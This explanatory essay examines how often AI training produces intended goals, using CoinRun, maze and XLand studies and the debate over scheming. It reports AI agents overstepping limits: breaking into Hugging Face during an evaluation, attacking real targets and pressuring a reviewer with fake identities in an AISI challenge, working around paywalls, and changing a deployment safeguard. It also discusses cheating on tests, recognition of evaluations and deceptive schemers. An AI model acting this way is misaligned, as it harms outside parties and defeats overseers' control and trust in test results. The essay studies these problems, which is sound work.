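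Stating the limit helped much more than leaving Astra to infer it. Similarly, in the office software tests, an explicit policy on when to ask for approval reduced Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Following a stated limit is closer to what the XLand agents did with their formulas, while inferring an unstated one is closer to the problem in CoinRun.

### Failures on real systems

Some failures in 2026 affected real organizations. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. The agents had exchanged messages, so their decisions to join were not independent.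 Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and alignment training.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The improvement from Sol to Astra therefore did not guarantee that the next version would be reliable. Because OpenAI held this model back, looking only at how released models behave would miss some of the failures that developers found.

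Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a token. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. Cases like these show that a failure can happen, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many similar tasks went well.

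In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, but argues that such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes".

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge that AISI gave to seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. The other 112 runs, or 92%, contained no such action.

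In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

AISI's figures also allow a breakdown by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
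| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% therefore depends heavily on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and it had failed at the same rate, there would have been about 26 failures. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created.

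The 8% comes from a test whose conditions probably made misconduct more likely than it would be in everyday use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behavior. The challenge was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat it as unsolvable within the rules.

The 92% is not a success rate for ordinary use either. An agent that quickly found the intended solution would have had no reason to break the rules, and one that got stuck early might never have found a way to. So an unknown number of the 112 runs may never have reached a situation where the intended goal and the proxy required different behavior. In ordinary use, a classifier might also block a harmful action the model tried to take, which would prevent harm but would not show that the model was pursuing the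 intended goal.

The failures look like goal misgeneralization. The agents remained competent and, according to AISI, took these actions to complete the challenge, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Some took these actions even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. But AISI had not specifically told them to avoid using the internet this way, and it can't yet be certain when they understood that their actions were real.

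### Most use resembles training

A model can perform well in everyday use just because most requests are like those it trained on. This is especially likely for a model such as InstructGPT, which was tuned on real customer requests. Most ordinary tasks can also be completed without breaking any limits, so a model that completed tasks by any available means would usually behave as intended.

Let $d$ be the share of tasks in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior, and let $q$ be the share of those in which the model follows the proxy. The share of all tasks that go wrong in this way is then

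$$f = d \times q$$

In OpenAI's replay, 0.063% of Astra's tasks drew the most serious flags. If one task in ten offered an opportunity for such behavior, Astra would have taken it 0.63% of the time, but if only one in a thousand did, the rate would have been 63%. The replay didn't measure how many tasks offered an opportunity, so its results are consistent with either rate.

Designed tests measure $q$ more directly, but only for situations their designers thought of. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's $q$ ranged from zero for the planted shortcuts to 19% for the warnings. Large samples of real work can reveal other kinds of situations, such as the one in which Astra changed a deployment safeguard, but they may contain only a few examples of each.

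### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. If a model reasons during a test about how it will be graded or monitored, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one the model had already seen in training.

Recent models often recognize tests. In OpenAI's replay, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. In Apollo's tests, Astra's output included a statement that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

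Anthropic also looks for recognition inside the network, where a model may represent a situation as a test without writing this down. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found that recognition had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's or Apollo's, which count only what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that recognition may be more common than the company believes.

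It is less clear how much recognizing a test improves a model's behavior. OpenAI compared the models again on only the replayed tasks where neither showed signs of recognizing a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Recognition that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage, though unspoken recognition might.

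More direct evidence comes from suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding from early 2026 that doing this to Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behavior. Ordinary test results were therefore somewhat too favorable, at least for that model. cheema argues that Anthropic has provided little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction for Mythos 5.2. The 43% figure measures how often recognition influenced a choice, not whether it made the choice better or worse.

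A model might also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. In AISI's simulated exercises, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as simulated, the 12% failure rate would be much weaker evidence about how it would act on real systems.

AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which would prevent harm from this kind of mistake. AISI is running further experiments on how Astra's beliefs about the simulation affect its actions.

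## How much the correct cases count toward a base rate

A successful test is evidence for the intended goal only to the extent that an agent pursuing a proxy would probably have failed it. Statisticians measure this with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two explanations:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{intended goal})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{proxy goal})}$$

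### What one success is worth

In CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place, an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 55.5% of the time, the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured for their scripted policy. If an agent that seeks the coin gets it 95% of the time, one success favors the intended goal by only about 1.7 to 1 (0.95/0.555). If the levels are independent, the ratios multiply, and ten successes in a row favor the intended goal by about 200 to 1.

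A failure is stronger evidence than a success, in the opposite direction. The coin-seeking agent fails in 5% of levels and the coin-blind one in 44.5%, so each failure favors the proxy by about 9 to 1 and cancels roughly four successes. Ten successes and two failures together would favor the intended goal by less than 3 to 1. Weighing a set of successes therefore requires knowing how many failures came with them.

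The result also depends on the assumption that coin-seeking agents get 95% of the coins. On these figures, an agent has to get more than about 80% before its record favors the intended goal. The ACE agent got 71.70%, so its record would favor coin-blindness, even though it turned back for a coin it had passed. If coin-seeking agents typically got only 75%, because they sometimes died on the way, the same record would favor the intended goal. Researchers can measure this figure instead of assuming it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used some test mazes that were unsolvable, so they took the returns of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest to expect.

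The figure for the proxy needs the same care. Over 50,000 levels, the standard CoinRun agent's 59.13% is too far above 55.5% to be chance, even though the agent ran past coins. A fair comparison would use an equally skilled coin-blind agent.

A likelihood ratio only updates the odds an observer started with:

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \text{LR}$$

Someone who started at 20 to 1 against the agent having learned the intended goal would end at about 11 to 1 in favor after the ten successes. Ideally, the starting odds would come from the base rate for similar systems, but nobody has yet estimated that rate well.

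### Tests that both goals pass

If an agent would succeed with either goal, each success has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does any number of successes combined. A million successes on levels with the coin at the right-hand end would therefore leave the odds between "get the coin" and "go right" unchanged.

This can happen even when the test situations are new. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Gopher received ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which it first had to ask the user for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, which looks like a success on a held-out test. But when an expression had no unknowns, it asked pointless questions such as "What's 6?" before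 answering. The goal "Ask at least one question first" fits Gopher's behavior on one and three unknowns as well as the intended goal does, so success on those expressions was no evidence against it.

Some tests fall between these extremes because, even in a distinguishing level, some of the best ways to pursue the proxy may also achieve the intended goal. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the corner, one of which passes the cheese. An agent that heads for the corner by a random one of these routes gets the cheese half the time. A success in that maze is therefore at most 2-to-1 evidence that the agent was pursuing the cheese rather than the corner.

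### What a strong ratio leaves open

A ratio of 200 to 1 compares the intended goal with one proxy, and says nothing about proxies that nobody considered. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for the probability of each possible goal $R$ after observing a run $\tau$:

$$\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

A goal left off the list has a prior probability $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ of zero, so no amount of evidence can bring it to the top.

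DeepMind researchers found such a goal while studying how agents learn from one another. An agent had to visit colored spheres in the correct order, and during training it could watch an expert do this. It performed well. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed it, although it could observe that it was losing reward. Until that test, following the other player had meant visiting the spheres in the correct order whenever the expert was there.

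Different parts of one agent can also reflect different goals. In the network Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun, one part chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The test with the passable wall ruled out "go to the wall" as the agent's goal, but the agent's behavior alone would not have revealed the critic's high estimates near the wall.

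An unintended goal may lead to different behavior from the intended one only in situations that no test has reached. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that pursues something else but knows its designers would penalize it for showing it. Both behave the same way in training. Any test that the deceptive system recognizes has a likelihood ratio of 1, however difficult or unusual the test is. Current models that recognize tests raise a milder version of this problem.

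### Which cases get reported

Researchers would need a fair sample of agents to estimate a base rate, even if they could identify every agent's goal with certainty. An agent tested on 50,000 levels counts as only one agent in that sample. GPT-6 Astra falsified no data in 20,000 of Apollo Research's runs. If those runs were independent, they would put the model's rate of falsification in that setting below about 0.015% with 95% confidence, but they would not show how often other models falsify data.

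The best-known failures are not a fair sample, because researchers built most of them to show that goal misgeneralization is possible. Shah and colleagues label some of their videos as cherry-picked and also provide randomly selected ones. The random videos help viewers judge how a particular agent usually behaves, but the researchers had already chosen the games and training conditions to produce the failure.

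Later work often cites these failures without discussing how researchers obtained them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, calls studies of goal misgeneralization the most direct empirical evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously, and then describes the CoinRun, maze and keys-and-chests agents. These agents are good evidence that such goals can emerge, but not of how often they do.

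DeepMind keeps a public spreadsheet of examples of goal misgeneralization. *Specification gaming examples in AI* announced a master list of a related failure, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designer did not want. Both invite readers to submit more examples, but neither announcement mentions a matching list of successes, which may not exist.

Successes are usually published as results about capability. A team whose agent runs past its target in a new level would probably treat this as a bug, change the training and publish the version that worked. A comparison in psychology, cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), suggests that such filtering can be severe. Positive results appeared in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Some of the difference may arise because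 researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

A closer example comes from machine-learning methods for solving differential equations. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results and found that 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. Weak comparisons can add to the problem. A review of 82 articles from this field, also cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, found that 93% claimed to outperform standard methods and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. It would be a similar mistake to present the standard CoinRun agent's 59.13% as a success without giving the rate for a coin-blind agent.

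*Position* (2024) argues that machine-learning researchers should routinely report negative results, and notes that one major conference already hosts a workshop for unexpected ones. In research on goal generalization, which results count as negative depends on the study. An agent that unexpectedly pursues the right goal is a negative result for a team trying to demonstrate misgeneralization. A preference for positive results can therefore hide agents' failures in work on capabilities and their successes in work on misgeneralization.

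These biases need not cancel out. Let $b$ be the true base rate, $s$ the chance that a correct case gets reported and $f$ the chance that a failure does. Then

$$\frac{\text{correct cases reported}}{\text{failures reported}} \approx \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

Suppose researchers have reported 30 correct cases and 10 failures. If the two kinds are equally likely to be reported, the base rate of correct generalization is 75%. If failures are ten times as likely to be reported, it is 97%, and if successes are ten times as likely, it is 23%. Nobody knows the actual ratio between the two reporting rates.

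### The cases side by side

The table lists the main documented cases, including some where the intended goal generalized only partly. The last column gives the kind of test and any important qualification.

| System | Intended goal | Proxy tested | Shift | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent, 2% of training coins random | Get the coin | Run to the right-hand end | Random coin in every level | Goal misgeneralization much rarer | Distinguishing, but similar levels in training |
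| CoinRun agents, coins in the rightmost 20% | Get the coin | Run right | Coin anywhere | Agents got coins throughout the level | Distinguishing |
| CoinRun agent retrained with ACE | Get the coin | Run to the right-hand end | Random coin in every level | 71.70% of coins, against 55.50% by accident | Distinguishing, with human help |
| Apple-collecting agent, 100-step episodes | Collect apples | Collect shields | Longer episodes | Took shields at about the random rate once monsters were gone | Distinguishing |
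| Maze agent, cheese near one corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese outside the usual region | Reached it in 71.4% of selected mazes | Distinguishing, mixed goals |
| XLand agent, changed goal | Satisfy the current formula | Satisfy the initial formula | New goal during an episode | Almost the same score as with its memory reset | Distinguishing |
| XLand agent, test games | Satisfy the formula | None named in advance | Games kept out of training | At least 82% of the estimated best return in about nine-tenths of games | Plain held-out |
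| SIMA 2 | Follow the instruction | None | Minecraft, absent from gameplay training | Completed 26 of 50 kinds of task | Plain held-out |
| FLAN | Follow the instruction | None in the main tests | Types of task left out of tuning | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets | Plain held-out |
| GENIES reward models | Prefer the response that follows the instruction | Several look-alikes | Probing shifts | Elicitation averaged 53% | Distinguishing, weak result |
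| Students of weak models | Give the right answer | Copy the supervisor | Questions the supervisor gets wrong | About 10% of the gap recovered in reward modeling, often over 50% for the largest students on language tasks | Distinguishing, partial |
| Model rewarded for good traits in health conversations | Do the task honestly | Pass the checks by cheating | Impossible coding tasks | Score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 | Distinguishing, partial |
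| Claude Sonnet 4 tuned on ethical advice | Avoid harm when tempted | Use harmful means to get ahead | Agent facing its own dilemma | Misconduct fell from 22% to about 1% | Distinguishing |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stay within limits | Finish by any means | Two kinds of opportunity to cheat | Cheated in 0% of runs in one test, 12% in another | Distinguishing, inconsistent |

Dividing the successes by the number of rows would not give a meaningful percentage, because the results use different measures and several rows describe the same game or even the same agent. Anyone counting would also have to decide whether Astra, the maze agent and the partly successful students belong among the successes.

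Even one small agent can be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to harvest trees and let it keep learning throughout. It learned to chop as fast as possible and drove the trees extinct, then recovered after they grew back. The researchers counted this as goal misgeneralization, but a commenter under *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* argued that the agent had succeeded in the end. InstructGPT's harmful answers are equally hard to classify. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* suggests asking how the labelers would have reacted to a polite refusal. InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labelers, but not others, would have scored the harmful answers highly.

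### Rates that depend on the training

An overall percentage also depends heavily on which training setups it includes. Suppose that agents learn the intended goal in 90% of setups where enough training situations separate it from the proxy, and in 10% of other setups. If a share $w$ of all setups have enough such situations, the overall rate is

$$b = 0.9w + 0.1(1-w)$$

This gives 18% if $w$ is one-tenth and 82% if it is nine-tenths. The agents are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the mixture of setups. A developer who knows which kind of setup it has would learn more from the separate rates than from either overall figure.

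The documented cases support conditional claims better than they support an overall rate. Agents often learn the intended goal when some training situations separate it from the competing one. The share of such situations needed varies from game to game, however, and the GENIES reward models kept preferring short responses despite counterexamples. The cases also suggest that models follow a limit more reliably when the instructions state it, as Astra did in AISI's exercises.

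*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest thing to a systematic sample. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object with a certain shape and color, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Twelve agents were trained on one goal, and the other 96 were trained on a second goal after the first. Each agent faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The researchers fixed this design in advance and included every combination in it, so they did not select agents for how they generalized.

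They then gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the agent's choices as

$$P(\text{choose } A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

With scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, this formula correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even between objects they had never been trained to seek. Shape usually influenced their choices more than color did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

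The researchers also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training. If $\phi$ lists the features of the training goal and $\phi'$ those of another object, then for an agent that starts with no preferences, the model gives

$$\frac{\text{value of } \phi'}{\text{value of } \phi} = \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^2}$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how readily the agent learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one with another. An object gains more value from training the more it resembles the goal in features the network learns easily. With 57 fitted numbers shared by 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, the model predicted preferences better than the simpler alternatives. It also worked for two-stage training when the researchers had fitted it only to agents with one stage.

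These results can't give a base rate for how often agents learn the intended goal. If an agent trained to find red crosses must choose between a red ring and a blue cross, neither choice is correct unless the designers have said whether they care about color or shape. The study also covers only one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. But it shows that researchers can sometimes use the details of training to predict how a goal will generalize, which is more useful to a designer than an average over many setups.

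### Whether a rough rate is better than none

Anyone deciding how much to worry about a new system still has to assume, if only implicitly, how often training produces the intended goal. People who know only the famous failures may assume that misgeneralization is the normal result. The correct cases would at least show that both outcomes occur and that fairly small changes in training can turn one into the other. A rough estimate based on both kinds of case is better than one based on failures alone, provided it gives a wide range and states clearly which systems it covers.

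A better estimate would require researchers to choose a class of systems and a set of distinguishing tests before training, then report the results for every agent, much as in Registered Reports. Shah and colleagues have asked for research into how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

Even a good estimate of the base rate might not hold for later systems. In the discussion of how hard the failures were to find, one commenter concluded that competent misgeneralization happens in unusual circumstances and "isn't the default in most situations". The person who replied agreed about the systems of the time, which were not very general or competent, but not about the more capable ones expected later.

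## What optimists infer, and how their critics answer

Researchers who know these cases still disagree widely about what to expect from more capable systems. In "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes (2023) disputes that figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance at 25% that things go "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction, according to *No, alignment isn’t solved* (Transformer, early 2026).

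Optimists argue that training usually finds the intended goal unless the data obscure it, that values carry over to new situations more easily than skills do, and that recent models have been easier to align than many people expected.

### How many goals fit the training data

Much of this dispute concerns *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In a report on the subject, the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out what people now call the counting argument:

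1. A model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because behaving well in training helps it to achieve that goal later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among high-scoring models so, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) points out that such arguments hold only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Optimists think the way neural networks learn provides such a reason.

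Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make their case with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything at all on new data. By the same reasoning, training should almost always produce networks that memorize. They illustrate this with a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get every training problem right is

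$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

The share of these functions that get more than half of the test problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate, yet real networks generalize to new addition problems.

Researchers can find networks that fail on new data by rewarding a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. In one experiment, such networks scored almost perfectly on the training data but below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network close to these networks that scored 98.5% on new data.

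Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes are equally probable if nobody knows a reason to favor one. Under this rule, an outcome's probability depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a 50% chance. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

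Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relies more on a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He concedes that this is not especially principled. Belrose and Pope answer that many researchers once had the same hazy feeling about memorization, and it turned out to be wrong.

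### Weighting the possibilities

The most detailed reply in the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apparently by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, defends a different way of counting. Many different settings of a network can produce the same behavior, and simpler rules have more settings that produce them. Suppose $n$ bits describe a network and a rule uses up $k$ of them. The remaining bits can have any value, so the share of all networks that follow the rule is

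$$\frac{2^{\,n-k}}{2^{\,n}} = 2^{-k}$$

To see how much this matters, suppose 1,000 unintended rules fit the training data, and each takes 10 bits more to describe than the intended one. Counting rules gives the intended one a chance of 1 in 1,001. Counting networks gives it

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1000 \times 2^{-10}} \approx 0.51$$

and an advantage of 20 bits would raise this to 99.9%. A network that memorizes arbitrary answers needs many bits to store them, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks generalize. The parody refutes only the unweighted version.

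The reply argues that the weighted count still favors schemers. A design that lets the remaining bits determine the goal, whatever they contain, is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. A capable schemer would give the right answers in training whichever goal it ended up with. Deception requires extra computation, because the schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The reply accepts this as evidence against scheming, but argues that it could be very weak evidence for a system that is already good at planning.

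The reply also concedes that counting arguments provide "negligible evidence for AI doom" if something else rules out scheming. Scheming of this kind is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and the reply doubts that it is a good way to think about current language models either.

Another commenter uses CoinRun to argue against counting all rules that fit the training data equally. When the coin is randomly placed in a few training levels, a vast number of rules still fit, but most are more complicated than "go to the coin", and the agents largely learned to go to the coin. The commenter also cites language models that follow instructions in languages absent from their tuning data, but adds that none of this means alignment is easy.

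Simplicity favored the wrong goal in the original CoinRun experiment, though, because "go right" was apparently easier to learn than "get the coin". Some maze agents and the GENIES reward models also kept their proxies despite counterexamples in training. Together, these cases support a narrower claim than the one optimists make: training tends to find the intended goal when pursuing the proxy loses enough reward and the intended goal is not much harder to learn.

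A successful schemer would never lose reward in training, so more training of the same kind would not push it to change. Only the network's inductive bias could then favor the intended goal, and the direction of that bias varied across the cases. In mazes, it favored the corner over the cheese, but it helped models trained on weaker models' labels give correct answers that those labels marked as wrong.

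Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behavior dramatically at a subtle sign that it could escape. However, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved somewhat better when it recognized a test. This shows that a network can learn to respond to such signs, though the behavior is not scheming.

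### Behavior and the parts behind it

Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that a model has a "goal slot", a part that holds its goal and could hold a different one without affecting its skills. They expect training to produce networks specialized for their tasks, because keeping skills ready for every possible goal is inefficient. On their view, a goal is a description of behavior, and a model has learned the right one if it behaves well in all the situations it is likely to encounter.

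Belrose and Pope compare this with a frog that snaps at flies but would also snap at any small black dot. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which of the two the frog was aiming at. They think there doesn't have to be one. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved successfully around the dots they met, most of which were flies.

Shah and colleagues also define goals by behavior, so goal misgeneralization can happen whether or not a network has a separate component that stores its goal. The CoinRun agent behaved well in every level it was likely to encounter until someone moved the coin. How much such good behavior shows therefore depends on how well developers can foresee what a system will encounter. They can do this for a video game, but when OpenAI replayed real coding tasks, it found misconduct that its designed tests had not covered.

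Another premise of "AI is easy to control" is that AI systems are "white boxes", because developers can read and change every number inside them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow. Mini and colleagues' study of a maze network supports both sides. They could steer the agent toward chosen places, but their attempt to weaken its attraction to the corner failed.

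One commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* suspects that the two sides have different systems in mind. The commenter is very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, and worries mainly about systems that are far smarter.

### Whether values extend further than skills

Beren Millidge argues that alignment will probably generalize further than capabilities. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, summarizes the case that Millidge and Pope make, which has roughly these steps:

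1. People generally find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it.
2. If they can give an AI system any preferences at all, these can therefore include preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet.
3. When the system is unsure what people want, it can ask them or act cautiously.
4. Its preferences can therefore guide it well beyond what it is currently able to do.

Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague. He doesn't know how to make one, but he is firmly against anyone making one.

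Pretraining makes the second step more plausible. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, told Transformer that a model trained on human text "understands human values fairly innately". A commenter under Byrnes's review lists relevant material, including millions of personal stories with other people's reactions, court decisions about right and wrong, and thousands of philosophy books.

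Soares (2022) argues for the opposite conclusion in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some team will eventually build a system whose skills generalize so well that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its greatest feats. He expects the good behavior it showed earlier to turn out to be shallow at that point. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but once people could reason about reproduction, they didn't make leaving more descendants their goal, and they invented contraception.

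Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage Byrnes quotes, explains why skills and values might differ in this way. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it has no error to correct when a wrong goal produces the right behavior in every situation tested. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* adds that the bias toward simplicity helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned". On this account, a misaligned system could still understand what its supervisors want.

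The weak-to-strong experiments offer a rough check on Yudkowsky's claim. Students recovered much less of the gap when learning which chat replies people prefer than on language tasks, many of which have factual answers. This fits Yudkowsky's asymmetry, but students also did poorly on chess puzzles when they had the weakest supervisors, and the correct answer to a chess puzzle doesn't depend on anyone's values. What a student learned in pretraining may therefore matter more than whether the task concerns facts or values.

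Neither "capabilities generalize further" nor "alignment generalizes further" holds for every system, because individual agents have failed in the way each side predicts. The original CoinRun agent kept its skills but lost the intended goal. The XLand agent that fell into the chasm seems to have kept its goal but lacked the skill to reach it.

Millidge's argument also requires the system to act on human values, not just understand them. The GENIES reward models, for example, often favored natural-looking text over the response that followed the instruction. The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues is more encouraging, because documents explaining the reason behind the examples determined which value the model generalized. In OpenAI's midtraining study, however, the difference between models trained on good and bad examples shrank as the tests became less like the training documents.

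*Broadening the training set for alignment* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that classifying situations as simply inside or outside the training distribution is too crude, because generalization depends on how far outside a situation is and in what ways. It recommends training on a broader range of situations. Most of the documented successes involve shifts that left much unchanged, such as a new language for a familiar kind of request.

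### Systems that change their own situation

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the comparison with evolution because, he argues, humans became much more capable in a short time for reasons specific to evolution, and he sees no reason for AI training to repeat this. As Byrnes summarizes one of his points, human abilities grew quickly when people began passing large amounts of knowledge to each other, which other animals can't do. Language models already absorb human knowledge on a large scale, so they have no similar jump ahead of them.

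Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope leaves out that people also judge which ideas make sense, discard the others and build on what remains. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models could not yet do this to any significant degree. He expects later ones to do it in every field.

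A system that learns in this way creates its own distribution shift, because each discovery gives it new options. Byrnes illustrates this with a fictional designer, Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and a drive to explore, and tests them successfully in prehistoric Africa. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. She designed all of these drives, but she could not have predicted how people would act on them once they had so many more options.

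Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that the human case did not turn out so badly. People have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants might one day spread through the universe. Byrnes answers that whether Ev, the personification of evolution, would be satisfied depends on exactly what she wanted, and that AI developers should take her surprise at the result as a warning.

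Byrnes considers several reasons why developers might do better than Ev. People could stay involved and give their opinion on each new option, as they mostly do with current models, but he doesn't expect this to last as systems become more autonomous. A system might also apply its inventiveness only to its assigned task, not to finding new ways of satisfying its own drives. He considers this "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". Finally, developers can examine a system's internals and supervise it continuously, which Ev did not do. Byrnes leans toward pessimism here too, though without much confidence.

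None of the cases of correct generalization follows a system through repeated rounds of its own discoveries. AdA worked out unfamiliar rules over several attempts, but it always received the game's goal as an input. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good conduct survives later changes to the model, but they made those changes themselves.

Byrnes holds that nobody can settle the question by observing models that have not yet reached this stage. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. Both points have some force. If a prediction concerns only systems that don't exist yet, current systems can't refute it by behaving well or do much to confirm it by behaving badly. Researchers could still test a weaker prediction, such as whether good conduct learned on short tasks declines as agents work for longer and find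 more options for themselves.

### Whether recent models make alignment look tractable

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes how his expectations changed. Early in 2025, models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and deceiving people in evaluations. He was worried enough to write an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well". By November, Anthropic's automated audits showed large improvements, first in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then in Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

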